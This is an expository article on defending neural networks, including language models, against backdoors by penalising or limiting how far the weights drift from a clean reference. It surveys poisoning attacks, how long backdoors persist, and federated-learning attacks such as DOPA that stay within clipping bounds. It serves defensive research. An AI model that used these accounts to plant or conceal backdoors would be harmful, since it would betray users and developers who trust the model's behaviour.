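# Penalising drift from a clean model as a defence against backdoors

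## What a backdoor is and what it means to anchor a model to clean weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On every other input the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data, by controlling the training itself, or by publishing a finished model for others to download. One family of defences starts from a clean reference, a model the defender trusts to have no backdoor, and adds a penalty to training that depends on how far the model moves from that reference.

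### A stop sign and a change of language

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic image example in *BadNets*. They trained a network to find US road signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note pasted on the sign, and labelled those copies as speed limits. The altered examples are called poisoned data, and the yellow square is the trigger.

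The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without the trigger, was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer who tested the network on fresh photographs would have seen a loss of less than one point. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

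Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) carried out a comparable attack on a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on clean text mixed with poisoned text that switches from English to German after a trigger. Here ASR is the share of triggered prompts after which the model switches language, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts after which it does not. ASR came close to 100% with no loss of clean accuracy. In separate runs from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training tokens. Defenders cannot rely on finding so little poison by inspecting the data, which is part of the appeal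 of defences that act on the training instead.

A backdoor persists if it survives later training on data that does not contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the upper layers of a backdoored network, first trained on US traffic signs, on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network retrained from a clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The retraining did not change the lower, feature-extracting layers, where neurons that responded only to the trigger still fired.

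Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching models at least 1,700 further steps of clean text. ASR fell slowly, at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run it dropped faster at first than in another but ended higher, so a ranking of backdoors by persistence can depend on when it is measured. They left open whether such backdoors survive the full post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

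Other measurements spread over almost the whole range:

- Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a simple trigger in a language model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Clean fine-tuning on the same task brought ASR from 100% down to 70%.
- Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, worked with software-engineering agents. Clean fine-tuning cut ASR from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning afterwards, which rewarded the agents for solving coding tasks, left the figures at 20% and 8%.
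- In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), where a particular person's voice is the trigger, clean fine-tuning on one speech dataset left at most 2.3% ASR in the speech recogniser Whisper. The same dataset only lowered the average in Qwen2.5-3B from 46.5% to 32.5%.

Clean fine-tuning therefore has some effect on a backdoor, often a large one. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell which of these cases applies.

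### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the training examples. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) distinguishes two losses for a backdoored model. The clean loss measures errors on ordinary inputs. The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, so a low backdoor loss means the backdoor works. A defender wants a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss, but has no triggered examples to train on. Fine-tuning on clean data reduces the clean loss, but its objective has no term that raises the backdoor loss.

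The clean loss also does little to move the weights. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a backdoored image classifier for 100 epochs on 5% of its clean training data. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the backdoor's trigger was a second image blended faintly into the first. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.71% to 82.22%. The model already fitted the clean examples, so the gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted, were tiny and most weights hardly changed. Neurons closely tied to the backdoor received gradients no larger than the rest.

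In a related experiment, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on all the clean samples instead of 5% of them, which ruled out too little data as the reason the backdoor survived. They then drew a straight line in weight space from the backdoored model to the fine-tuned one and measured the clean loss and the backdoor loss along it. For three of four attacks, the backdoor loss stayed low all the way to the fine-tuned model. Further along the same line, the backdoor loss rose sharply while the clean loss barely moved. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early, because going further would not have reduced the clean loss.

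The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. Against the sticker-style BadNets attack, with 10% of the data poisoned, Wei and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning cut ASR from 95.03% to 1.48%. With 1% poisoned, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, measured an ASR of 99.83% after fine-tuning, on the same dataset and a similar network. They argue that heavy poisoning makes the network represent triggered images as a separate cluster, which is easy to cut off, whereas light poisoning leaves them mixed in with genuine images of the target class.

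That account probably isn't complete. Min and colleagues report that fine-tuning works against the blended trigger at 10% poisoning, but at the same rate Zhu and colleagues still measured 82% ASR after fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues 96%. The fine-tuning recipes differed, and the learning rate is a plausible explanation for the gap.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on data from the original distribution removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Training then reaches that point from any start, and starting from a poisoned model only makes it take longer. But the loss of a deep network has many low points, and the backdoor still works at some of them.

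### The penalty and where it came from

A distance penalty changes what training minimises. Write w for the model's weights, w₀ for the weights of the reference model, and L(w) for the ordinary training loss. Training then minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w − w₀‖²

The difference w − w₀ is the drift. The double bars denote its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. This is ordinary straight-line distance extended to millions or billions of dimensions. The penalty uses the square of that distance. The number λ sets the penalty strength, and a larger λ holds the model closer to the reference.

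The gradient of the penalty is λ(w − w₀), so at each training step the penalty pulls every weight back towards its reference value, in proportion to how far the weight has moved from it. This pull does not depend on the data, so it acts even where the clean loss is flat, which is where clean fine-tuning stalls.

The penalty was proposed for transfer learning rather than as a security measure. Transfer learning takes a network trained on a large dataset and adapts it to a smaller task. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, 2018) introduced the penalty under the name L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The usual regulariser at the time was weight decay, which has the same formula with w₀ set to zero and so pulls every weight towards zero. Li and colleagues thought this made little sense for a network whose starting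 weights already held useful knowledge, so they replaced the zeros with the pre-trained weights. Statisticians had long shrunk their estimates towards chosen values in a similar way. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method for reducing forgetting, had also penalised drift in neural networks, with a heavier penalty on the weights that mattered most to the old task.

Fine-tuning with L2-SP instead of weight decay raised accuracy on the new tasks, from 81.4% to 85.1% at telling apart 120 breeds of dog and from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes. Li and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned networks on their original task. Across four target datasets, networks fine-tuned with weight decay had lost between 14 and 24 percentage points of accuracy, and those fine-tuned with L2-SP had lost between about 4 and 5.

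Drift is defined only for weights that both models share, which matters for defenders too. A new task usually needs a new final layer, which has no counterpart in the old network, so Li and colleagues applied plain weight decay to that layer.

A defender instead values the reference for not having a backdoor. The penalty resists useful changes as well as harmful ones, and it preserves whatever w₀ contains, including any backdoor, so its security benefit depends on where w₀ comes from.

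### Three situations a defender can be in

In the simplest case, the defender starts with a clean model and has to train it on data that others supply, as companies do when they fine-tune their language models on customers' uploads. In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain that the customer controls the data, while the company controls the training algorithm and all its settings. Their survey is mostly about customers' data undoing a model's safety training, which shows on any harmful request and needs no trigger, but the same arrangement lets a customer insert a backdoor. The defender measures drift from the model's weights before fine-tuning, so drift starts at zero and the penalty limits how far the poisoned examples move the weights during training.

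A defender may instead receive a model that already has a backdoor, and have clean weights to compare it with. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) deals with a common case, in which a trusted base model is combined with a suspect adapter, a small set of extra weights that someone else trained to specialise the model. Removing the adapter restores the clean model. The drift exists before the repair begins and contains the backdoor as well as everything useful the adapter learned, so a pull towards w₀ acts on both.

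Defenders are in the hardest position when they have downloaded a suspect model and have no clean weights to compare it with. This is true of the developers Zhan and colleagues consider, who build agents on other people's models, and of the defenders in Wei and colleagues' experiments, who have a backdoored classifier and a small set of clean examples. The only weights they can use as w₀ are the suspect ones, and penalising distance from those helps to keep the backdoor. A developer who applies L2-SP to a downloaded model for Li and colleagues' original reasons unknowingly helps to keep any backdoor in it. Some repair methods for this situation need no reference model. CROW, one of the defences that *LoRA-Patch* uses for comparison, fine-tunes on a small clean set and encourages the model's internal representations to change smoothly from layer to layer.

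### Whose anchor, and which way to pull

Anchoring means adding a training penalty for distance from a reference model, measured in weights, internal features or outputs. The word entered the backdoor literature through research on attacks. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, used it for a loss term that keeps a model's outputs on clean inputs unchanged while the backdoor is inserted. The attacker sets the term's weight, λ. Defenders use the same mathematics for the opposite purpose, and some now use the word too. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning language models, the anchor is a safe reference point inside the model and the defender sets λ. The effect of a large λ therefore depends on who sets it, since it can hide an attacker's backdoor better or, if the defence works, weaken the backdoor.

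Defenders disagree about which distance to penalise, and even about whether to penalise distance or encourage it. Some would keep a clean model near its starting weights throughout training on untrusted data, so that it never learns the backdoor. Others would move a model that already has a backdoor back towards clean weights. Those who prefer to constrain outputs or internal features would leave the weights free to change, since a small change in weights can alter behaviour a great deal and a large one hardly at all. Min and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, who assume no clean reference, push the model away from the suspect weights while preserving its accuracy on clean data.

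## How the strength of the penalty decides what is kept and what is lost

A drift penalty also resists useful learning, so it helps only if it resists the backdoor more. How strongly it resists a given change depends on the penalty strength λ and on the curvature of the training loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction away from a minimum. A quadratic model of the loss gives this relationship exactly, but the model is only an illustration, and the worked examples use round numbers for the curvatures rather than measured values.

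### The share of a movement that survives

Consider a single direction in weight space, which is a particular combination of changes to the weights. Let w₀ be the reference position along it, w₁ the position where training would end without a penalty, and h the curvature. Near w₁ the loss is roughly (h/2)(w − w₁)² plus a constant, so training with the penalty minimises

(h/2)(w − w₁)² + (λ/2)(w − w₀)²

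At the minimum the two gradients cancel, so h(w − w₁) + λ(w − w₀) = 0. Solving for the drift gives

w − w₀ = h/(h + λ) · (w₁ − w₀)

The model keeps a fraction h/(h + λ) of the movement it would have made without the penalty. It keeps nearly all of that movement when λ is much smaller than h, half when λ equals h, and almost none when λ is much larger.

A network has as many independent directions as it has weights. If these directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, the formula applies to each one separately because the loss curves independently along each. Li and colleagues derive the result for L2-SP this way and warn that the assumptions simplify a great deal.

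The curvature of the loss in a direction reflects how much information the data contain about that direction. The textbook chapter *Weight Decay*, which covers the case where the reference weights are all zero, explains this with two noisy thermometers in the same room. Both readings rise and fall with the temperature, so the data closely determine the sum of their weights. The data contain almost no information about the difference, so the loss is nearly flat in that direction. Without a penalty, the fit may settle on weights of 501 and −499, even though 1 and 1 would predict far better.

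In a larger example from the same chapter, with 200 weights and 300 training examples, the curvatures run from 0.04 to 3.2. A λ of one third keeps 10% of the movement in the flattest direction and 91% in the steepest. The penalty therefore filters out whatever the data support weakly, and it stops a backdoor if the data support the backdoor weakly.

### Training a clean model on untrusted data

Suppose a defender fine-tunes a clean model on a customer's data, some of it poisoned, and sets the penalty strength λ. Suppose also that learning the task takes one unit of movement in a direction with curvature 1, and learning the backdoor takes one unit in a direction with curvature 0.1.

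| λ | Share of task movement kept | Share of backdoor movement kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The weakest penalty hardly affects either movement, and the strongest removes nearly all of the backdoor movement but also half of the task movement. The gap between the shares of task and backdoor movement that the model keeps is widest when λ is the square root of the product of the curvatures, here about 0.32. The model then keeps 76% of the task movement and 24% of the backdoor movement. A larger λ improves the ratio between the shares, but the ratio stays below 10 to 1, the ratio of the curvatures, and approaches it only when little of either movement is left.

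If both curvatures are 1, both shares become 1/(1 + λ), so no value of λ reduces the backdoor more than the task. If the backdoor direction has the higher curvature, the penalty removes useful learning faster than it removes the backdoor.

Curvature may be lower for the backdoor because the training loss is an average over all examples. If a tenth of them carry the trigger, and only those respond to movement in the backdoor direction, the curvature there is a tenth of what it would be if every example responded. But curvature also grows with the strength of the signal. In a linear model it is the average squared size of the input along the direction, so a trigger about three times as strong as an ordinary feature makes up for appearing in only a tenth of the examples, and the defender controls neither the trigger's strength nor how often it appears.

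Zhang and colleagues study the same question from the attacker's side. They approximate the drift from tuning a clean model on clean data plus a proportion p of poisoned examples as −p · H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the clean loss and g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples. The flatter the clean loss is in some direction, the further the poisoned examples can move the weights in that direction. A defender's penalty changes H⁻¹ to (H + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This adds λ to the curvature in every direction, and in directions where the clean loss is completely flat, only the penalty limits the drift.

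They also find that a small drift is enough to plant a backdoor in a simple classifier if the trigger is strong and sits on features that hardly vary in clean data, such as a blank corner of a picture. This is bad news for defenders, because a small drift incurs only a small penalty.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. *Weight Decay* shows that stopping after t steps at a given learning rate resembles training to the end with λ ≈ 1/(learning rate × t). A learning rate of 0.005 and 400 steps give a λ of about 0.5. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, such a run completes 87% of the task movement and 18% of the backdoor movement without any penalty. An experiment on penalties therefore needs an unpenalised run of the same length, because researchers may otherwise credit the penalty with protection that came from the short training. If training continues, the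 unpenalised model goes on to learn the backdoor, while the penalised one stays near its compromise.

### Pulling a suspect model back to clean weights

Suppose instead that the defender has a backdoored model, the clean weights it came from, and clean data for re-training. The clean data contain no triggers, so we assume the clean loss is nearly flat in the backdoor direction. Wei and colleagues' measurements along a line in weight space fit this assumption.

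With h = 0 the formula gives a share of zero for any λ above zero. Even a very weak penalty removes the backdoor in the end, so what matters is how long it takes. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining drift by (1 − learning rate × λ), and after many steps the fraction left is about

exp(−learning rate × λ × steps)

After 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, 98% of the backdoor movement remains with λ = 0.01, 82% with λ = 0.1 and 14% with λ = 1.

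Whether a strong penalty harms the task depends on what the reference model can already do. If the clean model already performs the task, the penalty and the clean data move the task weights towards the same values, so a strong penalty does not harm the task. If the reference model can't perform the task, as when it is a general base model that someone else has specialised, the penalty also reverses useful weight changes. With a task curvature of 1 and λ = 1, half of the useful change is lost, almost all of it within the same 400 steps.

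In the quadratic model, a weak penalty over a long run works better than a strong one over a short run. Reducing the backdoor movement to 14% takes 40,000 steps with λ = 0.01 and 400 with λ = 1, but the task loses only 1% of its movement instead of half. This advantage depends on the clean loss being flat around the suspect weights. If it has a slight dip there, with a curvature of 0.01, then λ = 0.01 removes at most half of the backdoor movement, however long training lasts, whereas λ = 1 removes 99%.

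### When the suspect weights are the only reference

If the suspect weights are used as w₀, the drift is zero when training starts, so the penalty has no gradient. The clean loss is flat in the backdoor direction, so it has no gradient there either, and the backdoor does not move at any λ. If the clean data do push the weights slightly away from the backdoor, the penalty resists that push, more strongly at larger λ.

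### Elastic weight consolidation

Unlike the plain L2 penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls harder on the weights that matter more to what the model already does. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it so that one network could learn several tasks in turn. Training on the new task minimises

L(w) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²

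where i numbers the weights and Fᵢ is the estimated importance of weight i to the old task. The estimate comes from the Fisher information, which is the average squared sensitivity of the model's log-probabilities to that weight. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old task's loss. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that hold the weights at their old values, with stiffer springs on the important ones.

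They tested EWC on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled into a fixed random order, with a new order for each task. Ordinary training on a second order made the network forget the first. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting, but the network could not learn the second order properly. With EWC, the network learned the second order and remembered the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting, though it makes new tasks slightly harder to learn.

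The advantage is smaller when only the new task matters. Li and colleagues added Fisher weights to L2-SP and found no real difference in accuracy on the new task. On the original task, the fine-tuned networks lost 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points less accuracy than with plain L2-SP.

For backdoors, EWC can be worse than the plain penalty. Its kept share is h/(h + λF), and a defender has to estimate F from clean data. This estimate is near zero in directions that clean data never exercise, and the backdoor is likely to lie in one of them, so EWC would penalise it only weakly. If F is 0.01 there and λ = 1, a clean model trained on poisoned data keeps 91% of the backdoor movement under EWC, compared with 9% under the plain penalty. For a suspect model pulled towards clean weights with the same λ, the share left after 400 steps is 98% under EWC, compared with 14% under the plain penalty.

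The Fisher estimate is also unreliable for weights it rates as unimportant. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on the Atari game Breakout and added noise only to combinations of weights that, according to the estimate, had no effect on the output. If the estimate were right, the score would not have changed, but it fell about as much as when they spread the noise over all the weights, with less on the important ones.

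If the suspect weights are the only reference, low importance in the backdoor direction helps the defender, because the penalty then lets the weights move in that direction. *REFIT* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2021) used EWC this way to remove watermarks, with the watermarked model as the reference and F estimated from clean data. A watermark is a hidden response that a model's owner plants to prove ownership, and some watermarks use a trigger pattern, as a backdoor does.

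The high learning rate, not EWC, removed the watermark. Earlier attempts had fine-tuned at a rate of 0.001, which Chen and colleagues found too low to change the weights much, so they started at rates such as 0.05. With only a fifth of the training data, this fine-tuning could lower accuracy by about five points on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. EWC recovered up to three points when data were scarce, and the watermark still fell below the level needed to prove ownership.

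### A hard limit instead of a penalty

A penalty makes drift costly but sets no maximum. The alternative is to choose a maximum distance γ and enforce it after every training step. If the drift is within γ, nothing happens. If it is larger, the training program shrinks it to exactly γ without changing its direction:

w ← w₀ + (w − w₀) · γ/‖w − w₀‖

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, apply such a limit to each layer separately. Poisoned examples that produce larger gradients cause more drift under a fixed penalty weight λ, but they cannot move the model past a fixed limit γ.

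In the quadratic model, a binding limit on drift gives the same solution as some penalty. Without a limit, the clean model in the earlier example would move one unit in the task direction and one in the backdoor direction, a total drift of 1.41. A limit of 1.04 produces the same weights as λ = 0.1, and a limit above 1.41 has no effect.

The penalty and the limit differ more when the defender is repairing a suspect model. Suppose the model has moved one unit from the clean reference in the task direction and one unit in the backdoor direction, and the clean loss is flat in the backdoor direction. If the limit on distance from the reference is 1.1, training can stop with all of the task movement and 46% of the backdoor movement intact, because that point fits the clean data and is within the limit. A penalty would keep pulling the backdoor movement towards zero.

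For linear models with a convex loss, every penalty strength λ has a matching limit γ on drift. The match holds at a stationary point of the penalised loss, where its gradient is zero. Gouk and colleagues argue that it breaks down in deep networks because in practice people stop training when accuracy levels off. In their experiments, the training loss was often still falling at that point. A defender who picks λ therefore does not know what maximum drift it implies.

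In tests on seven image datasets with ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, the hard limit on L2 distance gave higher accuracy than L2-SP on six, by margins ranging from under half a percentage point to more than nine. These results make a hard limit a serious alternative for preserving useful learning, but they don't show whether it blocks attacks better, because the tests used ordinary fine-tuning tasks without backdoors.

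### Where real networks depart from the model

The formula predicts how far the weights move, but a defender cares about the attack success rate (ASR), which is not proportional to that distance. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of a clean image classifier from those of a backdoored one and added growing proportions of the difference to the clean model. ASR rose sharply while accuracy on clean images stayed level.

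They also merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, giving each a weight of a tenth. A BadNets backdoor then worked on only 0.2% to 0.3% of triggered images, so a tenth of the backdoored model's movement away from the base model was too little to keep the backdoor working. A trigger designed to exploit a weakness already present in the shared base model worked on 27% of triggered images in one dataset and 84% in another. This kind of trigger has some effect even if no one has poisoned any of the models, so no penalty that pulls towards the base model can remove that effect entirely.

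A similar jump appears as the number of poisoned examples grows. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the backdoor in adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter language model became statistically detectable at 15 poisoned examples, worked about half the time at 19, and worked more than 90% of the time at 23. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 15 examples or fewer were enough for the backdoor to work reliably.

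If there is a threshold, where it lies determines how much useful learning a defender must give up. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, if the backdoor stops working once less than half of its movement remains, λ only needs to exceed 0.1, and the model keeps 91% of the task movement. If the backdoor still works with a tenth of its movement, λ must exceed 0.9, and the model keeps 53%. Clean accuracy gives little help in choosing λ, because Li and colleagues found that it varies smoothly with λ and so may not show where the backdoor fails. A defender without the trigger also cannot measure ASR.

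A real network's loss is not quadratic, because curvature changes as the weights move, and a task and a backdoor can share directions instead of having one each. The quadratic approximation also does not account for Chen and colleagues' result. Under the formula, when the suspect weights are the reference, the hidden behaviour should stay in place at any λ, and a higher learning rate should only speed up convergence. But in a real network, large steps can carry the weights out of the region where the approximation holds.

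A large change to the weights is not enough to remove a backdoor, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) tested 1,000 copies of a backdoored model with random noise added to the weights, scaled to the difference between that model and another one. The copies had low clean accuracy but still had a high attack success rate.

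Values of λ from different papers are not on the same scale. Only the ratio of λ to curvature matters in the formula, so rescaling the loss changes the effect of a given λ. *Weight Decay* has to double its λ from 1/3 to 2/3 to reproduce one of its own training runs with a standard library, because the library's loss lacks a factor of one half.

Differences between research papers are larger. Kirkpatrick and colleagues use a λ of 400 for their Atari games, which multiplies raw Fisher values. Chen and colleagues rescale the Fisher values so that the largest is 1, then cap each one at 1/(λ × learning rate), because a higher value would make the penalty push a weight past its reference in a single step.

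In Zhang and colleagues' attack on outputs, where the attacker sets λ, the penalty has weight λ/(1 + λ) and the ordinary loss has weight 1/(1 + λ), so raising λ also weakens the ordinary training signal. When their attacker used an L2 penalty on the weights with λ = 0.5, the attack success rate was still 93%, although the worked example would keep only 17% of the backdoor movement at that strength. The scale of λ or a low threshold could explain the mismatch. Final drift would be a better basis than λ for comparing experiments on the same network.

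## The case for holding a clean model near its start while it trains on untrusted data

A clean model has no backdoor, and poisoned examples can only add one by changing its weights. Limiting how far the weights can move therefore limits the effect of those examples. The defender does not have to find the poisoned examples, guess the trigger or know how many there are, which is an advantage because 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

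Suppose that, on a given input, the clean model scores the right answer above the attacker's answer by a margin m, and that one unit of drift can change this margin by at most K. Then the model cannot switch to the attacker's answer while the drift is below m/K, whatever the training data contain. This holds for every trigger. But K can be very large in a deep network, which makes the safe distance tiny, and a well-chosen trigger can shrink m before training begins. Both problems have occurred in experiments.

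### Norm clipping in federated learning

Researchers have tested limits on drift most often in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current model to a random selection of clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received.
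3. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the shared model.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot search them for poison. A malicious client can also enlarge its update so that the averaging does not dilute it. Norm clipping adds a step before the averaging, in which the server replaces each update Δ with

Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M)

The server chooses the bound M, which applies the hard limit from the previous section to each client's update instead of the total drift. With 30 clients holding equal amounts of data and M = 3, no single client can move the shared model by more than 0.1 in a round.

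In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. The handwriting itself acted as the trigger, with no added pattern. One attacker took part in every round and knew the clipping bound.

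Limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the main task, while a limit of 5 did not stop it. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit of 3 rarely affected them. Sun and colleagues also added a little Gaussian noise to every weight (noise setting 0.025). Combined with the limit of 5, the noise weakened the attack and did little harm to the main task.

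Some features of the experiment favoured the defence. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, so their updates worked against the backdoor. Sun and colleagues also warned that an attacker who could plan over several rounds might find a better strategy within the bound.

An attacker can benefit from planning over several rounds because the server measures each update from the current shared model, not from the original clean one. At 0.1 per round, one attacker's contributions could add up to a drift of 10 over 100 rounds. Clipping therefore limits how fast the model can move but, unlike a hard limit around fixed clean weights, doesn't limit how far it ends up from its start.

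### Attacks that fit within the bound

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) responded to Sun and colleagues' 2019 work. It gave the attacker unusual inputs that no honest client had, so honest clients' data did not correct the backdoor. Clipping shrinks the large updates that ordinary training on poisoned data usually produced, but the paper suggests that an attacker can still insert part of a backdoor slowly over a series of attacks.

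Later attacks needed less movement. In *FTA*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a limit on update length that the server resets each round by discarding the largest and smallest updates and averaging the lengths of the rest. This weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but failed on a fourth, FEMNIST, where honest updates were much larger (1.2 at round 10, compared with 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST). A limit loose enough for those updates also left room for the attacks. The FTA attack uses a different, barely visible trigger for each image. Clipping weakened it less than it weakened the earlier attacks, and it ended with an attack success rate above 98% on FEMNIST.

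In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a harder setting for the attacker, who controlled one client in 100. The server picked ten clients per round, so the attacker could expect to take part about five times in the attack's 50 rounds. Training began from a clean model that already classified CIFAR-10 images. Qin and colleagues compared DOPA with two earlier attacks, Neurotoxin and A3FL, at two clipping bounds.

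| Attack | Malicious clients out of 100 | ASR without defence | ASR with a bound of 1.0 | ASR with a bound of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 63.50% | 3.35% | 0.53% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.20% | 99.24% | 23.69% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 100% | 79.36% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 100% | 90.64% |

The bound of 1.0 stopped only Neurotoxin. The bound of 0.1 greatly weakened A3FL when there was one attacker but hardly affected DOPA. If clients hold equal amounts of data, five updates of length 0.1, each averaged with nine others, together add at most 0.05 to the drift. With a bound of 1.0 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015, DOPA still reached 100%, although Sun and colleagues used much more noise.

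Part of this success needs no drift. Qin and colleagues tried a DOPA trigger on a model that had never received a malicious update, and it worked on 50.38% of images. In the terms of the bound above, the trigger had already reduced m to zero or less on about half of the images, so the defender could not have protected them even by freezing the model. The triggers did not transfer in this way on the harder Tiny-ImageNet dataset, but DOPA still reached 90.45% success there under clipping, so low drift was enough even without this initial advantage.

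*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark of federated learning without a central server, reports similar results. Under norm clipping, the strongest of three attacks reached a maximum ASR of 75% to 84%, depending on the dataset and how evenly the data was divided among participants. The two weaker attacks reached 24% to 58%.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, measured how much tighter bounds reduce accuracy. Sixty participants trained models on handwritten digits and exchanged updates with their neighbours. A tenth of the participants were malicious and used a BadNets trigger. With a bound of 0.05, the models did not learn the task. A bound of 0.25 reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 40% but greatly lowered accuracy. Bounds of 0.5 and 1 lowered accuracy less, but the attack success rate approached its undefended level.

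They then had each participant limit its neighbours' updates to 0.1 and its own, which it had reason to trust, to 1. After 200 rounds, ASR was zero and clean accuracy was 96%. This is the best result for clipping, and it suggests that a limit works better if it applies only to what the untrusted data contribute. However, the attackers relied on a fixed trigger and enlarged updates, which clipping handles well, so the experiment does not show that using two limits would stop an attack like DOPA.

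### Lisa and the alternation between safety data and user data

Companies that fine-tune language models on customers' data run the training themselves, so they can measure drift from any checkpoint. Most tests in this setting use openly harmful data without triggers, such as harmful requests paired with compliant answers. These tests measure a harmful score instead of ASR. The score is the share of answers to new malicious requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe.

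Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, combined a drift penalty with the company's own safety data. Their method, short for "lazy safety alignment", trains for 100 steps on safety data, then for 900 on the customer's data, and repeats the cycle. Write f(w) for the loss on the safety data and h(w) for the loss on the customer's data. The two stages minimise

f(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_user‖²

h(w) + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_safe‖²

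Here w_user is the checkpoint at the end of the last stage on customer data, w_safe is the one at the end of the last stage on safety data, and the defender sets the penalty strength ρ. The squared distance is called a proximal term.

The reference moves at every switch, so the penalty does not limit the total drift. In the quadratic model from the previous section, if ρ equals the curvature, each stage on the customer's data moves the model half of the remaining distance to where that data would take it. Five such stages would cover 97% of the original distance if the safety stages did not pull the model back. Lisa therefore depends on the safety data as well as the penalty.

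In the main experiment, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 51.6 and a task accuracy of 94.95%. Alternating between the two datasets without a penalty reduced the score only to 49.0. Lisa, which adds the penalty, reduced it to 40.2 with an accuracy of 94.84%. Fine-tuning on clean reviews alone still gave a harmful score of 34.6, so Lisa prevented about two thirds of the increase that the harmful examples caused.

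Separate runs with the same share of harmful data show the effect of the penalty strength:

| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 49.0 | 95.41% |
| 0.01 | 50.0 | 95.87% |
| 0.1 | 47.4 | 96.33% |
| 0.5 | 41.7 | 95.87% |
| 1 | 40.9 | 95.07% |
| 5 | 37.1 | 94.61% |
| 10 | 36.3 | 94.50% |

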